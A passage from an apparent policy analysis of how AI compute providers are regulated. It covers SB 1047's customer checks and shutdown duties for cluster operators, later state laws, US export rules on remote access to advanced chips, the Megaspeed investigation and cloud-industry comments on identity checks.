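Only the attorney general could sue an operator under the bill. The maximum civil penalty was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations, which an operator would reach after about 100 of them. The maximum penalty for a first violation would equal about one hour's rent for the customer in the example. Under the federal cloud rule, the maximum penalty for a $100 million contract would have been $200 million, but that rule covered only foreign customers.

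The attorney general could seek these penalties even if nobody was harmed. Developers faced much larger penalties, up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill didn't expressly limit this penalty to developers, so the attorney general might have tried to use it against an operator whose failure led to a disaster. However, the separate amounts for operators suggest that the legislature didn't intend this.

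A court could also award damages or issue an injunction, for example ordering an operator to start checking its customers.

### How the provision changed between February and August

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists 12 versions of the bill. The basic customer check stayed in the bill from the first version to the last, but most of the other terms changed. The table compares the bill as Wiener introduced it (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024), the July text (California Legislature, *Bill Text*), and the final version.

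| | Introduced, February 7 | Amended, July 3 | Passed, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator assesses whether the customer intends to | Deploy a covered model | Train a covered model | Train a covered model |
| Repeat checks | Every year | Before each repeated use | Before each repeated use |
| Ability to shut down | "In the event of an emergency" | Any resources training or running the customer's models | Same as July |
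| Public price list for the cluster | Required | Required, with exceptions for research and public bodies | Not required |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute | $50,000 |
| Who can request records | Attorney general or a new Frontier Model Division | Same as February | Attorney general |

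Changing "deploy" to "train" matched what operators had to assess to the threshold, which had always concerned training. The threshold also became easier to apply. The February version covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so operators would have had to keep re-estimating how much compute that took as algorithms improved. By June, the bill had a minimum training cost of $100 million, which an operator can compare with its own invoices.

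Wiener wanted the price list to give small start-ups the same access to compute as large companies, a different purpose from the rest of the section. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could give better terms to businesses they owned or favored. The legislature dropped the requirement in August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, whose organization also sponsored the bill, attributed this to warnings from start-ups and larger companies about unintended consequences.

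The August amendments also made operators' penalties much smaller. Under the February version of the bill, an operator that failed to check a customer could in principle have owed 10 percent of the development cost of a model it had no part in designing. For a $100 million model, that would be $10 million, 200 times the final amount. Another late addition protected privacy by letting operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an individual's.

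The final version of the shutdown duty no longer indicates when an operator should act. It requires operators to be able to shut down a customer's resources, but it doesn't mention emergencies, clearly require operators to act if they see something alarming, or give any official the power to order a shutdown. Until August, the bill expressly allowed courts to order the full shutdown of a dangerous model. Calvin noted that the amendments removed that wording and relied on courts' general power to issue injunctions.

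### How this differed from an operator license

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 1047 did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". That is accurate for operators as well as developers. An operator could have opened a cluster without getting permission or registering it. The attorney general would have had to find out which companies ran large clusters before asking any of them for records.

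No regulator would have supervised operators day to day. The August amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, which could have requested operators' records. The state agency that took over some of its work would have set the compute thresholds and issued rules for auditors, but it would have had no power to inspect or close a data center. If an operator ignored its duties, the attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court, whereas a licensing regulator could have threatened to revoke the operator's license.

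As passed, the bill also did not require operators to refuse service, although such a duty would have been easy to add. Developers had to publish their safety plans before training a covered model, so the bill could have required operators to look for a customer's plan online and refuse service if they found none. This check would have been simple, though it wouldn't have shown whether the plan was any good.

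### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by cost and size, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes a passage in which he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting but asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

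None of Governor Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 dealt with customer checks or an operator's ability to shut down chips. His objection to size thresholds applies to them indirectly, because the same threshold triggered the operator's duties, but it is weaker there. A developer's safety tests could be useful for a small, dangerous model, whereas an operator has little chance of noticing such a model among thousands of ordinary jobs, so customer checks need some minimum size to be practical.

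### The state laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on those recommendations, and it has been in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it has no equivalent of SB 1047's section on clusters. The only cluster in the bill is CalCompute, a proposed public cluster for researchers and start-ups, which SB 1047 had also included.

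New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both due to take effect at the start of 2027, also regulate developers. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Neither law makes cloud providers identify their customers or prepare to cut them off.

The sponsors appear not to have explained publicly why they left cluster operators out of SB 53. Wiener's statement in the July 2025 analysis of the bill discusses only developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill narrower than SB 1047, but its summary of SB 1047 didn't mention the duties of cluster operators. The committee did note that SB 53 wouldn't require developers to be able to shut down their models. Once the legislature had dropped the shutdown requirement for developers, it would have been odd to keep it for their suppliers.

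The July 2025 version contained one provision that might have involved cloud providers. It would have barred developers from using contracts to stop certain suppliers from reporting concerns about catastrophic risk to the attorney general. The provision covered suppliers whose goods or services related to managing such risks, which might include a cloud provider that guarded a developer's model weights. It would not have required suppliers to look for concerns to report.

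A likely reason for the omission is that SB 53 relies on publication. A developer can publish its safety plan and test results, while an operator has little to publish except confidential information about its customers. The law's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state already knows who those companies are, so it doesn't need cloud providers to identify them. Customer checks would be more useful for finding the hidden or hostile developers Wiener had in mind in 2024, who are unlikely to publish a safety plan.

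## Export licenses that depend on a data center's customers

The state laws that followed SB 1047 did not regulate cluster operators, but federal export controls increasingly did. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a data center outside the United States needs a US license before it starts providing a large amount of compute to a Chinese company. An operator in Malaysia, for example, can break US law by accepting such a customer without a license. This rule probably comes closer than any other US rule in force to making operators licensed gatekeepers.

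The license still differs from the one Microsoft proposed in 2023 because it covers the export of particular chips, or a change in how someone abroad uses them, rather than the operation of a data center. If an operator's customers have no ties to the countries concerned, they can train models of any size.

### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to ship advanced AI chips to China. A year later, BIS extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they receive the chips. The same rule applies to companies headquartered in Macau and the other countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore couldn't buy H100s for a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur without a license.

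But it could rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. When a customer in Shenzhen uses a server in Singapore, only data crosses the border.

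Reuters found an example in Chinese tender documents in 2024. Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through an intermediary for an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia would have needed a license to ship the university the same chips. Amazon said it complied with US law. The purchase was small. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for SB 1047, $28,000 buys 11,200 chip-hours, enough to use eight H100s for about 58 days.

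Larger rentals followed. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. Egan and Heim's customer checks treat heavy data traffic to a country of concern as a warning sign. If the account is accurate, it also exposes a weakness in these checks, because data carried on hard drives creates no such traffic.

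### What investigators have found about Megaspeed

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Press reports have raised suspicions that it serves Chinese customers remotely, which was generally legal before November 2026, and that some of its chips ended up in China, which would have been illegal without a license.

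There is reasonable evidence for the rentals. The New York Times' October 2025 investigation *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used trade records to trace nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Most came from the US branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. The data centers that received the chips appeared to serve customers in China, which the newspaper called "not necessarily illegal". The Thai news outlet Thairath names Alibaba as one of Megaspeed's main clients.

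No authority has publicly established that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 into potential export violations. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation. As of November 11, 2026, neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed faced reported charges, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

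Singapore has instead investigated whether companies made false declarations when they bought servers. Koh (2026) reported in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* that the authorities found insufficient evidence against Megaspeed's former director, partly because they had received little information from abroad. Police warned her for playing down her role at the company. They were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

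The case is therefore weaker support for controlling rentals than it may seem. Proof of smuggling would show that someone broke the existing controls on shipments. The argument for a new rule depends on the rentals, which Megaspeed could offer without breaking any clear rule.

### Approving data centers in advance

BIS first brought data centers into export licensing by making approved ones easier to supply. Under its validated end user program, the government vets a foreign company once, and exporters can then ship it specified goods without a license for each order. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened the program to data centers in certain countries, excluding China and the other arms-embargoed countries. BIS wanted "trusted end users that meet certain prerequisites" to get AI chips quickly and reliably.

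An operator applying for authorization had to tell the US government about its ownership, physical security, cybersecurity, and current and prospective customers. A committee of officials from several departments then decided whether to approve the site. After approval, the operator had to file regular reports and admit inspectors, and the committee could revoke its authorization.

The program had the main elements of an operator license: permission in advance, continuing conditions, inspections and the threat of withdrawal. But it was voluntary. An operator could run its data center without joining and ask suppliers to apply for ordinary export licenses instead. An operator that lost its authorization could keep using its existing chips, although it would have more trouble getting new ones. Data centers in the United States didn't need the program, because chips delivered to them aren't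 exports.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have made this kind of approval far more valuable. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export advanced chips to almost any country, with broad exceptions for 18 close allies. It limited how many chips most other countries could receive, and the largest projects in those countries would have needed an approved operator.

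The rule divided the validated end user program in two:

- A *universal* validated end user, with headquarters in the United States or an allied country, could build data centers in most of the world after a single approval. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
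- A *national* validated end user could come from a wider range of countries, but it needed approval for each country where it wanted to build. It could install roughly 320,000 advanced chips per country by the end of 2027.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025), a trade law firm, the aim was to give large clusters to companies and countries willing to accept safety and security measures. An approved operator would have to protect its buildings, networks and chips, vet its staff and report to BIS. These conditions applied to the operator regardless of what its customers did with the compute.

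The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning unpublished ones trained with at least 10^26 operations. A foreign customer could train such a model on American servers and then download it, so BIS added a "red flag", its term for a warning sign that a company has to look into before going ahead with a deal. A cloud provider training such a model for a foreign customer was supposed to consider whether the customer would take the weights abroad without a license. If the provider ignored the warning, BIS could later argue that the provider had known about the violation.

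This was a limited duty to examine large training runs. It depended on the customer's nationality as well as the size of the run, and a provider could resolve the doubt without stopping the job. Still, it linked a possible license to the total compute used in a training run, whereas the November 2026 rule's threshold measures the combined power of the chips serving a customer.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15, 2025 as the main compliance date and January 15, 2026 as the date for the operators' basic security obligations. Chipmakers and several foreign governments had objected to the rule, and on May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, along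 with the control on model weights.

On the day it suspended the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that chip suppliers might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies and the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning applied to these uses regardless of the amount of compute, and operators could still rent to ordinary commercial customers.

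### Customer checks for H200 buyers in China

In January 2026, BIS loosened its controls on chip shipments but made customer checks a condition. BIS (2026) agreed to consider applications to ship H200-class chips to China and Macau case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP, the export-control measure of computing power, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

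Under the license conditions, the data center that receives the chips must follow what BIS calls "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The license applicant must also list remote users with locations or headquarters in eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm what the chips can do.

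These conditions make the license depend partly on the data center's customers, as Smith had suggested to the Senate in 2023. Smith had in mind trusted companies in countries about which the United States had only some doubts, but here the operator may be Chinese. BIS can study the operator's list of users before granting a license, but American inspectors would find it hard to learn later who was really using a data center in China. The laboratory tests don't help identify users, because they examine only the chips.

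### The Remote Access Security Act

Also in January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The 2018 law that authorizes most US export controls lets the government regulate exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require a license for renting out a chip, as it can for shipping one.

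The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and appears to have gone no further by early December 2026. If it became law, BIS would have to write rules on which chips, customers and amounts of compute to cover before it could require any cloud provider to refuse a customer under the law.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS then restricted rentals without waiting for the Senate. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the company doing so knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. (BIS now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order, but the rule covers ordinary AI chips.)

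The control thus still applies to the chip. BIS has made the customer's identity part of the chip's "end use", which export law already allowed it to control, but has not declared that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without wholly abandoning it.

#### The threshold

Compute becomes significant above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. The H100 in the earlier examples performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 1,000 trillion, so its TPP is:

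1,000 × 16 = 16,000

Using 8-bit numbers gives the same result, because the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity in the Senate bill of December 2024 and the federal reporting rule, under which an H100 could count once or twice depending on the precision. The threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

Newer chips reach it sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them are enough.

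A cluster of 750 H100s is tiny by the standards of frontier training. It costs perhaps $22 million to $34 million at the per-chip prices given earlier, and amounts to about 0.05 percent of Colossus 2. At 40 percent efficiency, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in:

10^26 ÷ (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 333,000,000 seconds

That is more than ten and a half years. The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have applied to clusters about 133 times as large, measured in 16-bit operations.

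The low threshold makes more sense for BIS's purpose, which is to limit what Chinese companies can do with American chips. A model doesn't need 10^26 FLOP to compete with good American ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 750 could supply that in about five months. The rule also covers running models for users, which can take far fewer chips than training.

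Because TPP measures speed, the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay below the threshold, even though it would do more than 200 times as much computing as a company that exceeded it by renting 1,000 for a day. But an operator can tell whether it has reached the threshold by counting chips, without estimating the size of a training run.

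#### Linked data centers

A customer can't avoid the limit by dividing its rental between "linked" data centers, because BIS adds up their compute, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

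This addresses part of the problem that led Seferis and Fist to propose pooling providers' reports, but only when one company controls all the sites. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators, and each operator might not know about the other two rentals. BIS's summary of the rule is also unclear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. It refers to compute for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another, so a cautious operator would add those customers' compute together.

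#### Knowledge and changes of use

An exporter needs the license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoided finding out. Nvidia would therefore risk breaking the rule if it sold thousands of chips without a license to an operator whose main clients were well known to be Chinese, even if the contract didn't name them.

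The operator takes over this responsibility after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian company runs 5,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. The subsidiary counts as Chinese because of its parent, but the operator needs no license to serve it because 600 chips have a TPP of only 9.6 million. If the customer then asks for 200 more at a linked site in Indonesia, the total would rise to 12.8 million. The operator would have to get a license before agreeing, even if it had bought every chip lawfully years before.

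Such a change of use counts as a transfer, and the rule applies to whoever possesses the chips, including companies that had no part in the original export. An operator also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, so a server assembled in Taiwan is still controlled if it contains the chips.

In practice, until BIS approves the service, the operator must refuse any request that would take a Chinese customer past the threshold. Neither SB 1047 nor the federal cloud rule would have required an operator to refuse a customer for lack of government approval. Under the 2018 export law, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can bar a company from receiving American technology.

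The new control applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The unfinished cloud rule would have made the Texas operator identify that customer, and the Remote Access Security Act could let BIS require a license.

#### Vetting the customers

BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator that sells to a reseller must ask who the reseller's customers are. If Shenzhen University had wanted 1,000 chips instead of a $28,000 account, it could not have avoided the license requirement by going through an intermediary.

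These checks resemble Egan and Heim's, but they begin at a much lower level of compute and are meant to establish a customer's nationality. An operator that finds an American or Indian parent company knows enough for this control. It doesn't have to ask about the customer's safety tests or check whether the customer uses the chips as planned.

The customer's purpose matters in one case. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for an online shop or videos for a social network, because it sees no comparable security threat in them. A Chinese company could claim the exemption and then train a language model on the same chips. The operator would struggle to notice, because both kinds of system involve training, and a classifier that only separates training from other work couldn't distinguish them.

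#### When the rule took effect

Accounts of the rule give different dates for it. BIS announced it in a press release dated November 15, 2026, and released the text the next day. The Federal Register published it on November 19, and it took effect that day. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

Under the BIS text, data centers that were already providing significant compute to the listed companies before publication must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". For new sales, the license requirement began on November 19, although shipments already on their way could qualify for a 30-day grace period. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead reported that the 90-day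 period applies to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

The new control applies to data centers "wherever located", according to the BIS text, and depends on where their customers are headquartered. Johnson described the restrictions as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed countries, but shipments to those countries already needed a license.

The penalty for missing the February deadline is unusual because, in that passage, BIS threatens to restrict an operator's future supply of chips rather than to fine it. An operator with no plans to expand might decide to keep its Chinese customers, but most operators need newer chips every few years, so the threat should matter to them. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". Operators had reason to rely on BIS's own opinions when they signed the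 contracts.

#### Five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data center has no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the commerce secretary can add other countries to the list.

The requirement doesn't apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that the exporter files reports. This gives an American cloud company a commercial advantage, because it can equip a data center in Malaysia without this license while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But the exclusion covers only the five-country requirement. If the American company wanted to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, it would need a license like any other company.

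### Screening by nationality

The four export measures moved closer to regulating an operator's business, but they didn't consistently move closer to regulating frontier training.

| Measure | What the government approves | Customers of concern | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center validated end user program, October 2024 | A data center, as a recipient of chips | Any customer may be relevant to approval | None |
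| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Exports of chips and model weights; some operators, as recipients | Foreign customers training the most advanced closed models | 10^26 operations, for model weights |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Shipments to China and Macau | Unauthorized remote users | None for the data center; limits on each chip's power |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Exports of chips and changes in their use | Companies from Macau and D:5 countries | 12,000,000 TPP |

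The November rule requires a license if a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in a Japanese data center to run a customer-service chatbot, but not if a Japanese company rents 100,000 there to train a record-breaking model without testing it for dangerous capabilities. BIS reviews applications case by case and might well approve the one for the chatbot.

This result makes sense if the danger comes from the Chinese government's use of AI, and BIS's stated concerns are mostly of that kind. BIS says an adversary could use advanced models to improve its weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation, among other things. The rule does little to address the risk of any developer losing control of a powerful model. BIS could attach safety conditions to a license, but only for customers who need one.

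The rule could nevertheless make a broader scheme easier to introduce. Operators that serve foreign customers now have to trace corporate ownership, add up compute across sites and decline business that lacks approval. A law on frontier training would need the same procedures but a different test for who needs permission.

### How host countries and industry responded

Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Four days before the release, it had said in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies to take them into account. It also said that it acts when companies break Singaporean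 law, for instance through false declarations.

That position limits what the United States can expect from its new control. American agents needed Singapore's cooperation to inspect Megaspeed, and would need similar help to find out who was using a data center in Johor or Jakarta. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the export-control system. These threats could bring cooperation or encourage host countries to buy chips elsewhere.

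Days before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer critics who were questioning its handling of Megaspeed. BIS (2026) stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say this about their own regulations, and the statement leaves some doubt about how BIS itself would have written the rule.

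In early advice to operators, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for a wide range of industries and highlights the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comments to BIS. Both choices affect how many operators must vet their customers. A threshold ten times higher would exempt rentals of up to 7,500 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over a year.

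The policy also risks driving customers to Chinese chips, which is why Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese rentals in 2023. The November rule follows their advice by allowing small rentals and requiring review of large ones. How much business moves will depend on how many licenses BIS grants, and operators have little basis for predicting that number because BIS reviews applications "case by case."

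## What cloud and AI companies said, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to license the most capable AI models. In May 2025, leaders of both companies told a Senate committee that they opposed requiring government approval in advance. Between those dates, cloud companies and their trade groups objected to most of the duties that the federal government proposed for operators, although one group representing Microsoft, Oracle and IBM offered to accept a narrower version.

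### Licenses or rules on uses

Altman told senators in May 2023 that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). His "number one" recommendation was a new licensing agency, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. The agency would license and audit AI models, so it was Microsoft that added the license for data centers. That September, Microsoft's Smith told the Senate that the risks of frontier models were too important, and too little understood, to leave to "self-regulation alone".

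Other large companies wanted the government to regulate how people used AI. At Altman's hearing, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. A month later, Google told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, rather than a single new AI agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that regulating research and development would be counterproductive and would protect the companies already in the lead. NetChoice (2024), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also asked the government to enforce existing laws instead of creating an "AI Regulatory Agency".

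Rules on how AI is used would give the operator of a training cluster little to do. For example, a bank that uses an AI system to discriminate breaks the law long after training has ended, and the company that rented out the chips cannot foresee it.

### The comments on the cloud rule

The Commerce Department's proposed cloud rule of January 2024 drew more detailed responses because it would have required US providers to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) counted 522 submissions, compared with 21 in the preliminary round of 2021.

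In the earlier round, BIS reported that commenters generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, though most also warned of the burden. Some of the support came from outside the cloud business. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, said the Motion Picture Association wanted a definition of IaaS broad enough to cover domain registration and online advertising. *Cloud Service Providers Argue for 'Risk-Based Approach' To Prevent Abuse* (Friedman, 2021) reported that Microsoft and Google Cloud were already defending the security of their platforms and warning that regulation could do damage.

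In April 2024, Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft had therefore objected to broad identity rules both before and after publishing its blueprint. Those objections are compatible with the blueprint, in which Microsoft wanted customer checks mainly for sensitive uses of powerful models, because the cloud rule applied to anyone abroad who rented a server.

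BSA (2024), a software trade group, wrote that customer checks "can play an important role" if they focus on the most capable models. BSA and an alliance of 11 trade and security groups asked the Commerce Department to separate the AI reports from the identity checks, which the government had designed to catch hackers.

#### Whether identity checks stop determined actors

The alliance of 11 groups included the Information Technology Industry Council, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In their joint letter, published by CCIA (2024), they argued that asking for identification wouldn't deter attackers, who were unlikely to give their real details. They relied on a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. The Internet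 Infrastructure Coalition added that hackers could use stolen identities or move to uncooperative providers abroad.

The groups wanted Commerce to rely more on its proposed exemption for providers with good programs for detecting abuse, which look at what an account does as well as who opened it.

BIS also thought identity records could help investigators follow hackers from one server to the next and find their victims. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University, accepted that the checks wouldn't prevent every misuse but called them an important first step. Neither BIS nor the researchers offered data on how many attacks the checks would stop, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition was right to point out this gap.

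The advisory committee was studying hackers, though, who may need only one cheap server. A company that wants to train a frontier model has to negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and a stolen credit card would be of little use for that. It might still use a shell company, which is why Egan and Heim's design includes checks on ownership. The industry's objection is therefore weaker against checks on the largest customers than against the rule that Commerce proposed.

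#### Cost and scope

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that BIS had greatly underestimated the cost of identity checks:

| | BIS's estimate | The coalition's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 25 to about 1,800 | Possibly more than 17,000 |
| Time for one check | 20 minutes | 31 to 210 days, in a survey of banks |
| Cost of one check | $39 | $500 to $4,500, in the same survey |
| New accounts to check, per firm | 100 to 1,000 | Many more, if web hosts count |
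| Running or setting up a program | 330 hours a year | At least a year of engineering and upwards of $1 million for a smaller company |

The comparison of times is misleading. If $4,500 paid for 210 days of work, the bank's staff would earn about $21 a day, so the survey must measure the days that pass before a review is finished. The comparison of costs is fairer, and the banks still pay 13 to 115 times BIS's figure. But a bank's review of a client may go much further than a cloud provider's check would need to.

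Much of the disagreement about cost is about scope. The coalition feared that BIS's definition of IaaS would cover blogging platforms and virtual private networks. It also argued that a provider can't know which customers are foreign without checking everyone. BIS replied to similar complaints in 2021 by letting providers fit their programs to their size and risk. The coalition answered that BIS hadn't explained how much checking was enough, so cautious firms would do too much and small ones would face legal uncertainty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also thought small businesses would suffer most, and wanted the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order.

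#### Vague triggers and missing information

Providers would have had to report the training of any large model with "potential capabilities" useful for cyberattacks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that this could mean any model, since a criminal might use even a simple one to generate phone numbers. It also objected that BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later as an "interpretive rule", which would normally give companies no chance to comment. BIS said it left these conditions out because the technology moves quickly and Biden's order required regular updates.

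The researchers shared part of this concern. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that a model would meet the description if it could write computer code, as most recent language models could. They recommended a compute threshold, as did BSA, which suggested the 10^26 FLOP in Biden's order. BSA conceded that such a threshold would include customers who weren't training anything and miss small but powerful models. Feldgoise and Dohmen added that a developer could stay below it by dividing the work among several providers.

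The trade groups also said that providers lacked the information BIS wanted. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that providers "have no way of knowing" when a customer is training an AI model. That claim is too strong, at least for large runs. Heim and colleagues' interviews showed that providers know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and in 2026 experiments, researchers distinguished training from other work by power use alone. BSA more accurately said that providers often lack detailed knowledge of customers' data, that contracts may forbid them to look at it, and that they generally can't report whether someone has stolen a customer's model.

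BSA proposed instead that foreign customers be required to report their own compute to the US government. The cloud provider "could simply check" that the customer had done so. Heim and colleagues had similarly suggested that the provider ask for proof of notification before a large training run. BSA didn't explain what a provider should do if the customer had no proof, but a provider that asks for proof is already a kind of gatekeeper. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition preferred to let providers rely on a customer's own statement about its model, which is a weaker check because a dishonest customer could pass it just by lying.

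#### Privacy law

BSA's most serious legal objection concerned the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what cloud companies may tell the government about their customers. BSA read the act as requiring officials to get a subpoena for a customer's name and payment details, a court order for most other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. The cloud rule would have required providers to hand over much of this without any of these. The joint letter also asked Commerce to explain how the rule fitted with the act.

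When commenters raised European and Californian privacy law in 2021, BIS replied that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with national and international obligations, because either the laws didn't protect the information or an exemption applied. BIS never finalized the cloud rule, so it never had to publish a reply to the 2024 comments. The privacy objection applies more to reporting than to identity checks, because a provider that keeps the results of a check to itself discloses nothing to the government.

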